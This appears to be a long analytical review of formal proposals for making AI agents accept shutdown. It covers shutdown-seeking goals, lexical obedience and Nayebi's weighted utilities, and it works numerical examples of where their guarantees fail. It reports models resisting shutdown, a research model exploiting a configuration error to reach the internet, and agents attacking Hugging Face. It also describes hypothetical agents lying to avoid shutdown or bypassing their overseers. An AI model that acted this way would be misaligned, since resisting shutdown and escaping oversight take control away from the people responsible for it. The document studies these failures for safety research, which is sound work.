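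An agent that has already reached a working switch has little to gain from this, so the argument is stronger for agents that settle their policy in advance. Conitzer suggests giving the agent the goal of shutting down without help from other AIs, which might be enough to prevent this. He admits such scenarios may seem fanciful, but points out that the design is meant for AI that can think at or above a human level.

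### Whether developers stop after a warning

The theorem holds only if developers stop creating stronger AI once an agent has shut itself down. Their responses to other warnings in 2026 give some idea of how likely that is. Anthropic had committed to stop training powerful models temporarily if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It rolled back this commitment in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

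After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks while it strengthened its security and monitoring. It then continued smaller-scale work and held back some larger runs for longer. It restarted a large run on 28 August, and on 1 September it announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold and would be available soon. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which contains its capability thresholds. The new version may be stricter, but OpenAI still sets the thresholds that it has to respond to.

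In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company again paused training its most capable models. This pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of AI agents test its defences during the pause, then fixed the weaknesses they found. The safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them that it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

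Developers have also held back when no incident at their own company forced them to. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay in training its next model on 30 November. The delay will last six weeks, until January, unless the company extends it. Anthropic also decided to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research has continued during the delay.

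Amodei considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable because he believes people can build AI safely. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes him as adding that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He also said only a law could make every company comply with safety measures. Existing law does little to require this. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system. None fully specifies when the system may restart.

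In these cases, the companies stopped part of their work for days or weeks, improved their security and went on developing stronger models. OpenAI went further in late September, when it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, but it resumed frontier training a few days later. The theorem requires much more than this. Conitzer thinks that if developers keep making shutdown harder, something will probably go wrong eventually, for example because of a dangerous capability nobody anticipated. He notes that the same worry applies to any safety method that relies on shutting an AI down after a warning.

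The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI's pauses followed agents' unauthorised access to the outside world, while an agent that shut itself down cleanly would have harmed nobody. Its developers could be less willing to pause, since they might treat the shutdown as a fault in the product. If they instead used each shutdown to learn how to control the capability behind it, the shutdowns would at least give them time.

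### Wasted effort and dependence

The agent may spend time looking for a way to shut down when it should be working. If shutdown has strict priority, even a tiny chance of finding a way is worth more to the agent than any amount of work, so it should never stop looking. If shutdown instead has a finite value, such as 1,000 compared with 5 for an hour of work, the agent stops looking and starts working when another hour's search has less than a 0.5% chance of success.

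Changing the value of shutdown exchanges one problem for another. If shutdown had a value of 10,000, the agent from the earlier example would no longer delay it to do more work, because the 0.1% risk of losing access would now mean an expected loss of 10 per hour. But the agent would keep searching until its chance of success fell below 0.05% per hour. A penalty for delay makes such a high value unnecessary.

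Conitzer worries that a company might leave out the shutdown goal to avoid even a small loss of working time. Goldstein and Robinson call such losses a safety tax, and point out that a high tax encourages some companies to build dangerous systems without the protection. They suggest using shutdown-seeking agents to test a development process and then deploying agents with other goals. The deployed agents avoid the tax but lack the tripwire. Thorstad argues that whether a safety tax is worth accepting depends on how common resistance to shutdown is and what causes it.

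A useful agent may also shut itself down after people have come to depend on it. Conitzer imagines a powerful system that fails to shut itself down for years, becomes essential and then one day succeeds. People might be able to go back to an earlier, less capable system, but if a newly published discovery had shown the agent how to reach the switch, earlier systems might be able to use it too. He suggests an inner barrier that an agent gets past either immediately or never, so that any shutdown comes before people rely on the agent. This would also reduce the wasted effort, since a long search would be pointless.

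In June 2026, Anthropic suddenly withdrew two of its models from all users. Perez describes how the US government had ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from them, and Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. The withdrawal came three days after Anthropic released one of the models to the public, and the company restored access in stages by 1 July. People can plan for such an interruption if they have other systems to use. It is worse if an agent runs an essential service and has no replacement, because shutting it down could itself do serious harm. This would violate the condition that Carey and Everitt call caution.

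### Can adding the goal make a system less safe?

Conitzer also considers a weaker claim, that adding the shutdown goal to other safety measures can help and never reduces safety. The goal can help even if designers don't foresee every danger. Suppose they have prepared the inner barrier for hacking but overlooked persuasion. If the agent becomes good enough at hacking first, it still shuts down before it becomes dangerously persuasive.

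He says nobody can expect to prove even this claim without a further assumption. Leaving an unexpectedly powerful AI on might turn out to be good for people, in which case shutting it down would be a loss. The proof would have to assume that people want any AI with worrying capabilities to be off, even if this means giving up a good outcome they couldn't have been sure of.

That assumption isn't enough, because the shutdown goal can give an agent new reasons to do harm. Goldstein and Robinson consider whether the goal would make agents more eager to develop dangerous capabilities. They reply that such capabilities are useful for most goals, so other agents would want them too, and that a shutdown-seeking agent would use them only to switch itself off. This is a good reply when the alternative is an agent with an ambitious goal of its own. But an uncertain agent that defers to people may have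 little reason to get past its barriers, and adding the shutdown goal gives it one. The goal may also give it a reason to propose plans that people will refuse.

The benefit of the shutdown goal therefore depends on how safe the agent would be without it. Suppose the second goal alone has a 20% chance of leading to disaster, and the shutdown goal prevents half of those disasters. This lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, but the benefit disappears if the shutdown goal also causes a disaster in one in eight of the cases that would otherwise have gone well. If the second goal has only a 1% chance of leading to disaster, the benefit disappears at about one case in 200.

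These figures depend on the safety valve working equally well however the second goal turns out. If the same training process produces both goals, a fault that makes the second goal dangerous may also keep the agent from learning the shutdown goal. The safety valve would then be least reliable when the second goal is dangerous, which is when people most need it. Developers could make matters worse by relying on it, and Conitzer warns that the design shouldn't give them false confidence to rush ahead.

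## What does strict priority for the shutdown command guarantee?

Conitzer's agent would switch itself off at the first chance, even if nobody had asked it to. Benavoli and colleagues want an agent that shuts down only on command and never trades obedience for any amount of useful work. They start with the uncertain robot from the off-switch game, which learns what a person wants, and then rank the shutdown command above everything the robot learns.

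### Learning from a person's choices

They rebuild the off-switch game as a signalling game, in which one player has private information and sends a message to another player, who then acts on it. Here the person knows her preferences and the robot doesn't. Their example is an assistant for an employee of an online shop, who has to respond when a customer reports a defective product. She would normally refund the customer at once. The robot might recommend something new, such as asking the customer to send the product back for inspection. The game goes as follows:

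1. Chance settles the person's utility function and the random errors in her choices.
2. She sends the robot a record of choices she has made between different acts.
3. The robot uses the record to update its beliefs about her utility function.
4. It carries out the new act, leaves her usual act in place or defers to her.
5. If it defers, she either allows the new act or switches the robot off, which leaves her usual act in place.

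Her errors come from random noise, with standard deviation σ, in her estimate of each act's value. She nearly always chooses correctly when one act is much better than the other, but only about half the time when they are almost equal.

As in the original game, deferring is at least as good as the alternatives if she makes no errors, but a robot that is certain of her utility never defers if she makes any. Suppose σ is 1 and the robot is certain that the new act is worth 2 more to her than the usual one. It expects her to allow the new act 92% of the time, so deferring gains 0.92 × 2 = 1.84, while acting alone gains 2.

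Suppose the robot's estimate has a standard deviation of 3. It expects to gain about 2.36 by deferring, because she would stop many of the cases where the new act is worse. If the standard deviation were only 1, the robot would expect to gain about 1.87 by deferring, so it would act alone. A robot therefore needs to be uncertain to defer to an imperfect person, but uncertainty alone isn't enough.

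Benavoli and colleagues checked this result in a simulation. In each of 1,000 runs, they generated a utility function at random and gave the robot 30 noisy choices based on it, with σ equal to 1. They compared four ways of estimating the utility function:

- One method kept only the single most probable function, which they treat as equivalent to training a standard neural network.
- The Laplace approximation put a bell curve around the most probable function.
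- Expectation propagation fitted a bell curve by matching averages and spreads.
- The last and most expensive method kept the true, lopsided distribution and drew random samples from it.

The robot that kept only one function never deferred, which follows from the theorem because a robot with a single estimate has no uncertainty left. The other three methods led to similar decisions, and the sampling method came closest to the best ones. The more informative result is that the approximations that needed less computation did nearly as well as the one that needed the most, although the simulation used small, artificial problems.

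Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't estimate human preferences with a model that gives only point predictions, such as a standard neural network. This doesn't rule out a network that also estimates uncertainty. They first published these results in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), where they acknowledge two limits. The game has only one round, and the robot starts with the correct probabilities for the person's utility function, an assumption they consider unlikely to hold in real applications.

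### When a rational person looks unreliable

A robot can also mistake a hard choice for a human error. Suppose the shop employee cares about both cost and customer loyalty. A refund scores 2 on cost and 8 on loyalty, while a refusal scores 8 on cost and 3 on loyalty. If she weights cost at 0.4 and loyalty at 0.6, the refund wins by 5.6 to 5. If she weights them equally, the refusal wins by 5.5 to 5. She may have no fixed weights, so she may give different answers on different days if forced to choose.

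Benavoli and colleagues show that a robot that assumes she has a single utility function will interpret these reversals as errors. If it is also certain about that function, it will stop deferring to her, even though she is perfectly rational. They point out that developers usually collect preference data for language models by making people pick one of two answers.

Benavoli and colleagues' remedy is to let people say that two options are incomparable, and to have the robot learn several utility functions instead of one. They prove that no alternative is then better than deferring to a rational person. However, the robot can't rank some pairs of options, and in those cases it does nothing. They expect the robot to defer more often, since several functions are harder to estimate than one, but they don't prove this.

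They also answer several objections like those Neth raises. One is that an agent may need ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones. They reply that a robot can learn by the ordinary rules of probability and still represent a person whose preferences are imprecise. Another is that exact updating is intractable. They reply that approximate updating is better than ignoring uncertainty, as their simulation shows. They also argue that the person has no reason to lie, because the robot is trying to maximise her utility, although they expect deception to arise when several people and AI systems interact.

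These replies make the learning model more realistic, but they don't restore the guarantee that the robot will defer, because people's answers can still mislead it. Benavoli and colleagues also leave two problems unsolved. An agent might not update its beliefs as it should, and the person and the robot might hold different beliefs about the world, as in the File Deletion Game.

### Adding the shutdown command

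Strict priority is meant to keep the robot obedient even when its beliefs would lead it to act alone. To model this, Benavoli and colleagues pair every act with a setting of on or off. The shop's robot might stay on and request an inspection, for example, or shut down and leave the customer to a colleague. The person also gives a command, either to shut down or to keep running. They require three things of the robot's preferences:

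1. After a command to shut down, it never prefers to block the shutdown.
2. After a command to keep running, it never prefers to cause a shutdown.
3. Its ranking of tasks doesn't depend on whether it is on or off, and its preference between on and off doesn't depend on the task.

The third requirement makes shutdown work like an emergency stop, which has the same importance whatever the machine is doing. A standard theorem then allows the robot's utility to be split into a sum:

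total utility = value of being on or off + task utility

Suppose task utility ranges from 0 to 5. After a shutdown command, being off must be worth over 5 more than being on, or the robot might stay on to do the best task. After a command to keep running, being on must be worth over 5 more than being off. No fixed pair of values can satisfy both conditions, which is how Benavoli and colleagues rederive the dilemma in Thornley's theorems.

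The value of being off must therefore depend on the command. They give the robot a bonus for whichever setting the person has asked for:

| | Robot stays on | Robot shuts down |
|---|---|---|
| **Command to keep running** | Task utility + bonus | Task utility |
| **Command to shut down** | Task utility | Task utility + bonus |

Strict priority is a built-in preference for obeying the shutdown command. It differs from the fixed reward for being off, which the robot could collect by switching itself off unasked. If the bonus for obeying is larger than the difference in value between the best and worst tasks, the robot meets all three requirements. But the model treats the command as a fixed input, so it doesn't cover a robot that can influence which command it gets. It also doesn't include successors.

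### Why a finite bonus can fail

A bonus for obeying the shutdown command may outweigh the value of one task but not the value of several. Suppose the bonus is 6 and the robot could stay on to finish a task worth 5. It shuts down when the person tells it to. If it could stay on to finish two such tasks, worth 10 in total, it would ignore the command.

If there is no limit on the number of tasks, a larger bonus only postpones the problem. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because it hides every difference between tasks. Infinity plus 5 equals infinity plus 3, so the robot could no longer tell a good way of obeying from a bad one.

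The difficulty comes from the Archimedean property of ordinary numbers, which means that enough copies of any positive amount, however small, add up to more than any other amount. As long as a single number measures both obedience and work, enough work will outweigh obedience. To prevent this, Benavoli and colleagues give up the Archimedean property.

Perez says their result proves that an ordinary utility scale can't make disobedience impermissible, because the penalty would have to be infinitely large. This overstates the result. A finite bonus is enough for any fixed, finite list of acts, and it fails only when the value of the work can grow without limit. A designer could also subtract a penalty of 6 for each task the robot completes in defiance of the command. Two tasks would then be worth 10 − 12 = −2, and the total penalty would at least match the value of any number of tasks as long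 as none was worth more than 6.

### Obedience first, work second

Benavoli and colleagues instead use a lexical utility, which is a list of numbers in order of importance. Their list has two numbers. The first is 1 if the robot obeys the command and 0 if it doesn't, and the second is the robot's task utility. The robot compares options by task utility only when their first numbers are equal.

Suppose the person has told the robot to shut down. Shutting down with no work done has utility (1, 0), and staying on to complete a thousand tasks worth 5 each has utility (0, 5,000). The robot shuts down because 1 is more than 0, no matter how many tasks it could complete by staying on.

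Benavoli and colleagues state that this ranking is equivalent to the one given by a large enough bonus. On a fixed list of acts, the two rank every pair in the same way. The lexical version also handles any number of tasks, so within the model it guarantees three things:

- After a command to shut down, every way of obeying beats every way of staying on.
- After a command to keep running, every way of obeying beats every way of shutting down.
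- The robot picks the best task among the acts that obey.

An agent can give up the Archimedean property and still make coherent choices. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) extends expected utility theory to lexical goals in decision problems with many steps. It shows that such an agent still has a best policy, which sets a fixed rule for each situation and is best wherever the agent starts.

Benavoli and colleagues suggest that designers could add more layers, with obeying shutdown near the top, a developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) below it, and a user's requests lower still. Current language models don't reliably follow such a ranking. In Schlatter and colleagues' shutdown experiments, most models were more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

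### What uncertainty still does

The robot's uncertainty about the person's preferences now belongs entirely to the lower layer. While the command is to keep running, the robot can act, do nothing or defer, and the earlier results still apply. If it is unsure whether she would prefer an inspection to a refund and trusts her judgement enough, it asks her. If it is overconfident, it goes ahead without asking, but the upper layer still makes it shut down when she tells it to.

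This division depends on the assumption that human error affects only the lower layer. Benavoli and colleagues defend it by saying that a choice between on and off is simple enough for an imperfect person to understand. Their claim about understanding is reasonable, but people can understand a stop command and still misuse it.

People may fail to give the shutdown command. Perez describes an accident at a Massachusetts station in February 2026, in which a man was caught in an escalator and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. In a position like the escalator's, a robot with strict priority would treat the absence of a stop command as an instruction to keep running. It could choose a harmless act or ask for help, but it would never switch itself off.

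The command may also come from the wrong person. In another case that Perez recounts, a stranger changed his display name to match that of an AI agent's owner. The agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges. Strict priority would make this worse, because no loss in the lower layer could give the robot a reason to refuse. The robot needs a reliable way to check who is giving the command.

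A robot that isn't sure which command it has received must compare probabilities. Suppose it hears a garbled message and thinks there is a 40% chance that the person told it to shut down. In the upper layer, shutting down is worth 0.4 and staying on is worth 0.6, so it stays on, even if it is doing something dangerous. A designer could make obeying a shutdown command worth 10 and obeying a command to keep running worth 1. Shutting down would then be worth 4 and staying on 0.6. This makes the robot more cautious, but it would also shut down whenever it thought there was a 10% chance that the person had told it to.

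### When obedience is only probable

The robot could avoid much of this guesswork by asking the person to repeat the command. But strict priority gives it no reason to stop asking, since each repetition makes it slightly more likely to obey correctly. The same problem arises whenever the robot can do something to improve its chance of obeying. Suppose it can either start work or spend the day testing the receiver that picks up shutdown commands:

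| Plan | Chance of obeying a shutdown command | Task utility |
|---|---|---|
| Start work | 0.999999998 | 1,000,000 |
| Keep testing the receiver | 0.999999999 | 0 |

Testing the receiver raises the robot's chance of obeying the shutdown command by one in a billion. If the robot gives the upper layer strict priority, it runs the test no matter how valuable the work is. A robot with a finite bonus of 1,000,000 would value the extra chance at only 0.001 and start work. The bonus would have to exceed a million billion for it to choose the test. Conitzer's agent has a similar problem when it gives shutdown strict priority, because it never stops looking for the switch.

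The lower layer matters only when two plans tie exactly in the upper one. Such ties are common in Benavoli and colleagues' model because every act either obeys the command or doesn't. Once obedience is probabilistic, two plans will rarely have exactly the same chance of obeying. The robot will then almost never use its task utility, so what it has learned about the person's preferences will have almost no effect on what it does.

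The proof that the lexical utility meets the three requirements doesn't cover this situation, because it compares only acts whose on or off setting is certain. The lexical utility is also equivalent to a finite bonus only for such acts. When the setting is uncertain, the two can rank acts differently, as in the example of the receiver.

A designer could avoid the problem by having the upper layer score only the robot's decision. The robot would score 1 if it chose to shut down after receiving the command, whatever happened next. This is close to the model as Benavoli and colleagues wrote it, since the on or off setting is part of the act the robot chooses. Ties would be common again, and the robot would continue its work.

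But an upper layer that rules out only deliberate disobedience would give the robot no reason to make sure it can hear the command. If a task was slightly quicker in a basement without radio reception, the robot would go there, because it couldn't disobey a command it never received. The robot would also have no reason to check that its machines stopped when it decided to stop them. The designer therefore has to choose between an upper layer that covers these failures but leaves the robot little time for work, and one that allows work but protects people only from deliberate disobedience.

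### Driving to fetch coffee

Benavoli and colleagues recognise a version of this difficulty in other rules. Suppose a robot's highest rule is not to kill anyone, and somebody asks it to drive out for a coffee. Driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident, so a strict reading of the rule might forbid the trip.

They reply that obeying a shutdown command is a more manageable rule. The meaning of "shut down when told" is clear, while "be helpful" and "do no harm" need interpretation in each case. Designers can also work out the consequences of shutdown in advance and prepare for them. For instance, when an aircraft's autopilot switches off, a qualified pilot takes over, and a system without a human operator can go into a safe state. In their view, designers only need to make sure the surrounding infrastructure can handle the change.

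The reply answers the worry that the command is vague, and partly answers the worry that obeying it could do harm, but it doesn't remove the problem of small probabilities. On the way to the coffee shop, the robot might miss a command while driving through a tunnel, or damage its receiver in a collision. If the upper layer takes into account the probability of obeying, the robot should stay at home, just as it should under a strict rule against killing.

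The guarantee also depends on the infrastructure, which is a substantial condition. Perez cites this as an admission that a stop can't depend on the agent alone, and argues that the law should require outside controls that work without the agent's cooperation. He also points out that stopping a chemical plant abruptly can cause the release that the stop was meant to prevent, so trained operators have to shut it down in a set order. A robot with strict priority would shut such a plant down at once if that was what the command meant, however much the expected damage lowered its task utility. As with the half-finished building, the definition of shutdown has to include the safe order.

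### Allowing a small loss of obedience

The usual way to make a lexical ranking more practical is to let the agent give up a little of the higher goal. Galhotra, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2019) call this allowance slack in *Lexicographically Ordered Multi-Objective Clustering*. Their algorithms, which sort data into groups, may fall short of the best possible score on the first goal by a set proportion if this improves the score on the next.

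Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to agents that learn by trial and error. Their allowance is a fixed amount, τ, which they call the tolerance. With two goals, the agent chooses an action in three steps:

1. It estimates how well each action will serve each goal in the long run.
2. It discards every action that is more than τ below the best one on the first goal.
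3. It picks the remaining action that does best on the second goal.

With a tolerance of one in a million, the robot in the earlier example starts work, because the two plans differ by only one in a billion. The lower layer again affects the robot's choice, and so does what the robot has learned about the person's preferences.

The robot no longer gives obedience strict priority, though. Skalse and colleagues prove that their method finds a strictly lexical policy if, among other conditions, τ is smaller than the smallest difference in value between any two actions. In the example, this would require a tolerance below one in a billion, and the robot would go back to testing its receiver. Designers also generally can't know the smallest difference in advance. The proof assumes that the agent repeatedly tries every action in every situation, which here would include ignoring shutdown commands.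 It doesn't show that the agent will be safe while it learns.

For larger tolerances, Skalse and colleagues prove a weaker result. The agent may lose up to τ on the first goal at every step, and these losses add up. Once it has finished learning, its total loss on the first goal is at most

τ / (1 − d)

where d is the discount factor, the weight that the agent gives to the next step compared with the current one. If τ is 0.001 and d is 0.99, the total loss can be as large as 0.1. If d is 0.999, the limit rises to 1. When full obedience is worth 1 and disobedience 0, a limit of 1 guarantees nothing. An agent that plans further ahead therefore needs a smaller tolerance for the same protection.

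A tolerance can also make the agent's choices depend on which other options it has. Suppose τ is 0.0006 and the robot has three plans:

| Plan | Chance of obeying | Task utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9990 | 1 |
| B | 0.9985 | 2 |
| C | 0.9980 | 3 |

If the agent compares all three plans at once, it discards C for being 0.0010 below A, then chooses B for its higher task utility. If it first compares B and C, it chooses C because they are only 0.0005 apart, then compares C with A and chooses A. Its choice therefore depends on the order in which the plans are presented. Benavoli and colleagues describe consistency between comparing options all at once and comparing them in pairs as a usual minimum requirement of rational choice, and a strict lexical ranking satisfies it.

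A designer could instead set a fixed minimum, such as a 99.9% chance of obeying, and let the robot do the most useful work that meets it. The order of comparison would no longer matter, but the designer would have to know what level of obedience is achievable. If the best plan offered only 99.8%, no plan would qualify. Skalse and colleagues say the lexical approach has the advantage of not requiring this knowledge. But the two approaches are closely related. *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference* (2017) cites a result by Pineda and colleagues that turns a problem with fixed minimums into a series of lexical problems with slack.

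With any tolerance, the robot will give up a small chance of obeying for even a trivial gain. If τ is one in a million, it will accept almost that much extra risk of disobedience for work worth 0.01. A robot with a bonus of 1,000,000 for obeying would refuse, because the same risk would reduce its expected bonus by about 1. The tolerance protects obedience better when the work is very valuable, because it still limits how much the robot's chance of obeying can fall in each decision, whereas a large enough gain can always outweigh the bonus. In both cases the designer has to choose a number, and a safe choice depends on how much work the robot could do and how many decisions it will make.

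## What does Nayebi's five-part utility prove, and under which assumptions?

A finite bonus for obeying the shutdown command fails if enough useful work can outweigh it. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, keeps the bonus finite but caps the task's value. His agent also gets the bonus for asking permission before it acts. He set out the design in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* in July 2025, revised the paper that November and presented it at a workshop in January 2026.

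In the revised version, Nayebi claims to give the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game. The claim has to be limited to that game because Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, had already described a safety layer that stops an agent from resisting changes to its goals, and proved that the layer works in a wide range of model worlds without hostile forces.

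### Five utilities in one sum

Nayebi starts from Garber and colleagues' partially observable version of the off-switch game and lets the agent send messages. The agent can still act, switch itself off or wait, and it maximises a weighted sum of five utilities. The weights below are only an example.

| Utility | What it measures | Range | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting alone or for self-shutdown | −1 to 1 | w1 = 10 |
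| Switch access | Minus any change in the chance that the switch works | −1 to 0 | w2 = 7 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every sentence the agent utters is true, otherwise −1 | −1 or 1 | w3 = 6 |
| Low impact | Minus the average change in a set of other objectives | −1 to 0 | w4 = 5 |
| Task | The value of the outcome to the person | −B to B | w5 = 1 |

The low-impact utility adapts an earlier method, attainable utility preservation. Designers choose some objectives besides the task, such as keeping the power supply working or leaving the agent's own values unchanged. The agent compares how well the world would meet each objective if the agent made its move and if it did nothing. The agent can't see the whole situation, so it has to base this comparison on its beliefs.

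Under the waiting utility, the agent gets its 10 points whether the person approves the plan or switches the agent off, and it loses 10 if it switches itself off. It therefore gains from asking for human approval, not from being off, so unlike Conitzer's agent, it has no reason to search for the switch.

### Why the agent waits

The proof needs three conditions on the weights, which Nayebi calls weight gaps. In these, c is the size of the smallest penalty that the low-impact utility can give, other than zero. With B = 1 and c = 0.5, the example meets all three:

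- w1 > w3 + w4/2 + B × w5, or 10 > 9.5
- w3 > w4/2 + B × w5, or 6 > 3.5
- w4 > (2B/c) × w5, or 5 > 4

Now take an agent that sometimes acts alone or switches itself off, and replace each of those moves with waiting. Its total utility changes as follows:

1. The waiting utility rises from −1 to +1, a gain of 20.
2. Switch access can't get worse, since waiting leaves the switch alone.
3. Truthfulness falls by 12 at most, low impact by 5 and the task by 2.
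4. The agent gains at least 20 − 12 − 5 − 2 = 1.

An agent that ever does anything but wait could therefore do better, so the best policy always waits. The same method shows that replacing a lie with a true sentence gains at least 12 − 5 − 2 = 5, and that avoiding the smallest counted impact gains at least 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. These three minimum gains are the design's safety margins. The true margin for waiting is 13, larger than the one given in the proof, because replacing the move leaves the agent's message unchanged and so can't reduce truthfulness.

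None of this requires the agent to be uncertain about its goal. Suppose it is certain that its plan is worth 1 and that the person will wrongly refuse it, with a result of −1. A robot in the original off-switch game would bypass her. Bypassing her would gain this agent 2 on the task but lose it 20 on the part of its utility that rewards waiting, so it asks anyway. *The Oversight Game* (2025), which also models oversight without relying on uncertainty about preferences, highlights this feature of Nayebi's design. The design also removes the odd effect that Garber and colleagues found, where giving the person more information can make an assistant ask less.

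The agent asks even when asking is harmful. In the single-step game, it has only one plan to offer. If it knows the plan is bad and expects a careless person to approve it, shutting itself down would be better for that person, but it still asks. Nayebi uses a similar case to show that corrigibility doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In his example, the overseer always says yes, the plan is worth −2 and shutdown is worth −1, so a perfectly corrigible agent produces an outcome worth −2. An agent can also be beneficial without being corrigible, for instance if it disables its off switch and then does something mildly useful.

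Two parts of the result depend more on the rules of the game than on the utilities. As in the original off-switch game, the agent has no move that would let it keep running after the person refuses. The proof also assumes that waiting never damages the switch. Waiting itself doesn't, but the agent's utility depends on what happens after the person answers, and a plan she approves might cut the switch's power. In the example, that would lower the agent's utility by 7 points. Waiting would still beat acting alone by at least 13 − 7 = 6, but the theorem's claim that the switch always stays usable would no longer follow. The agent would at least have a reason to tell her about the damage, since its utility would be higher if she refused.

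### What happens when the utilities are slightly wrong

A real system would have to learn these utilities, and it would learn them imperfectly. Nayebi allows for a model error, which is the largest difference between the learned total and the true one, and a planning error, which is how far the agent's policy falls short of the best one. In a single step, the chance that the agent acts alone, switches itself off, lies or has a forbidden impact is at most

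(planning error + 4 × model error) × (1/Δ1 + 1/Δ2 + 1/Δ3)

where the Δs are the three safety margins. With the published margins of 1, 5 and 0.5, the second bracket is 1 + 0.2 + 2 = 3.2. If both errors are 0.01, the chance of failure is at most 0.05 × 3.2 = 16%. To get it below 1%, the whole error term has to be below about 0.003.

That is a strict requirement for a total that can range from −29 to 17. If each of the five learned utilities could be wrong by 0.001, their weighted sum could be wrong by 0.029, and the bound would be about 37% even with perfect planning. Multiplying all the weights by ten wouldn't help, because it would also multiply the model error by ten.

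The theorem requires a limit on the largest error in any situation, but the paper's abstract describes learning each utility to a small mean-squared error, which is an average. If the learned truthfulness utility is wrong by 2 in one case in a million, its mean-squared error is only 0.000004, but the largest error in the total utility is 12 and the theorem's guarantee no longer applies. An agent that searches for high-scoring moves could well find that one case.

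If the person is vigilant and shutdown is harmless, the single-step theorem also shows that she benefits on average when the error term is at most g / ((B + g) × 3.2), where g is the average task utility when none of the failures occur. For g = 0.5, this limit is about 0.10, which is much easier to meet than the limit for a 1% chance of failure.

### Why the multi-step guarantee needs a short-sighted agent

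The multi-step theorem covers an agent that plays T rounds and maximises the sum of its rewards, with discount factor d. The chance of any failure in those rounds is at most

E × C × (1 + 1/d + 1/d² + … + 1/dᵀ⁻¹)

Here E is the planning error plus 4 × model error / (1 − d), and C is the sum of 1/(Δ − L) over the three margins. L is the most that one move could change the value of all later rounds:

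L = 2 × (w1 + w2 + w3 + w4 + B × w5) × d / (1 − d)

The theorem assumes that every margin is larger than L, so that nothing the agent could gain later makes a violation worthwhile now. Nayebi doesn't say in the revised text how small d must be for this, but a limit follows from his conditions by simple algebra. Call the smallest margin m:

- The low-impact margin is c × w4 − 2B × w5, and c is at most 1, so w4 is at least m.
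- The truthfulness margin is 2w3 − w4 − 2B × w5, so w3 is at least m, and w2 is larger than w3.
- The waiting margin is 2w1 − 2w3 − w4 − 2B × w5, so w1 is at least 2m.
- The weights in L therefore add up to more than 5m, and L is more than 10m × d / (1 − d).

L can be smaller than m only if d is below 1/11, or about 0.09. Using the larger waiting margin, which leaves out the unnecessary loss of truthfulness, raises this limit only to 1/9. With the example's weights, d has to be below about 0.0085, so the agent would give the next round less than a hundredth of the weight it gives the current one.

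Nayebi is more optimistic in the July 2025 appendix, which states that designers can meet all three conditions for d up to 1/3 by raising the weights, if c is 1, and for higher values by clipping the rewards. But the appendix covers the effect of raising each weight separately. Raising w4 forces the designer to raise the three weights above it, and all of these increases make L larger. Clipping still requires d to be below 1/2, because if every round's reward stays between −K and K, no margin can exceed 2K, while L becomes 2K × d / (1 − d). The version published in February 2026 leaves the condition unchanged.

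The agent can be unsafe in cases the theorem doesn't cover. Suppose d is 0.9 and the truth would make the person switch the agent off, while a single lie would keep it running for many more rounds. The lie loses the agent 12 on truthfulness and at most 7 on low impact and the task. Staying on earns it 10 for waiting in every later round, which is worth about 90 today. If the waiting utility is zero after shutdown, as its definition suggests, the agent does better by lying, because the reward for asking permission gives it a reason to stay on. To address this, a designer could continue the reward after the person orders a shutdown, which would be a form of utility indifference.

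Making the agent short-sighted weakens the theorem in another way. A violation in a late round barely lowers the agent's total discounted utility, so an almost perfect plan may still contain one. The bound on failure therefore grows by a factor of 1/d with each round. With the example's weights and d = 0.008, the sum in the formula for five rounds is about 246 million, and the bound is informative only if E is below about one in eight billion.

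### Other gaps in the multi-step result

Nayebi also gives a multi-step bound on the person's welfare relative to what it would have been if the agent had shut down at the start. Here, g is the lowest average task utility in any situation where nothing has gone wrong. The bound guarantees a benefit only if g is at least B. Since no step can be worth more than B, every safe situation would have to produce the best possible result, and even then the formula allows no error. Both the July 2025 and 2026 versions have this problem.

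The problem arises because the proof allows that shutdown could have been worth B at every step. If shutdown is always worth 0, the comparison with shutdown drops out, and the same reasoning guarantees a benefit whenever g is above 0 and the chance of failure is small enough. Designers could therefore probably repair this result, but they would still need a very low discount factor to keep the chance of failure small.

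The multi-step game also tracks gradual loss of control with a meter that runs from 0 to 1. If the agent never makes a move that raises the expected reading, the chance that the meter passes a level λ within T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/2T). For λ = 0.9 and T = 10, this bound is 96%, so it rules out very little. The agent's utility doesn't include the meter, so the agent has no direct reason to keep it low.

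Soares and colleagues' requirement about successors holds by definition. The game has a command for creating new agents, and Nayebi specifies that every agent created with it inherits the same utilities and weights. He doesn't prove that an agent would choose to pass them on. In the building site example, the agent might write the software that controls the cranes as an ordinary file, without using the command. The person would still have to approve the file, but she might not notice that it ignores shutdown commands.

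### Is a weighted sum still a single reward?

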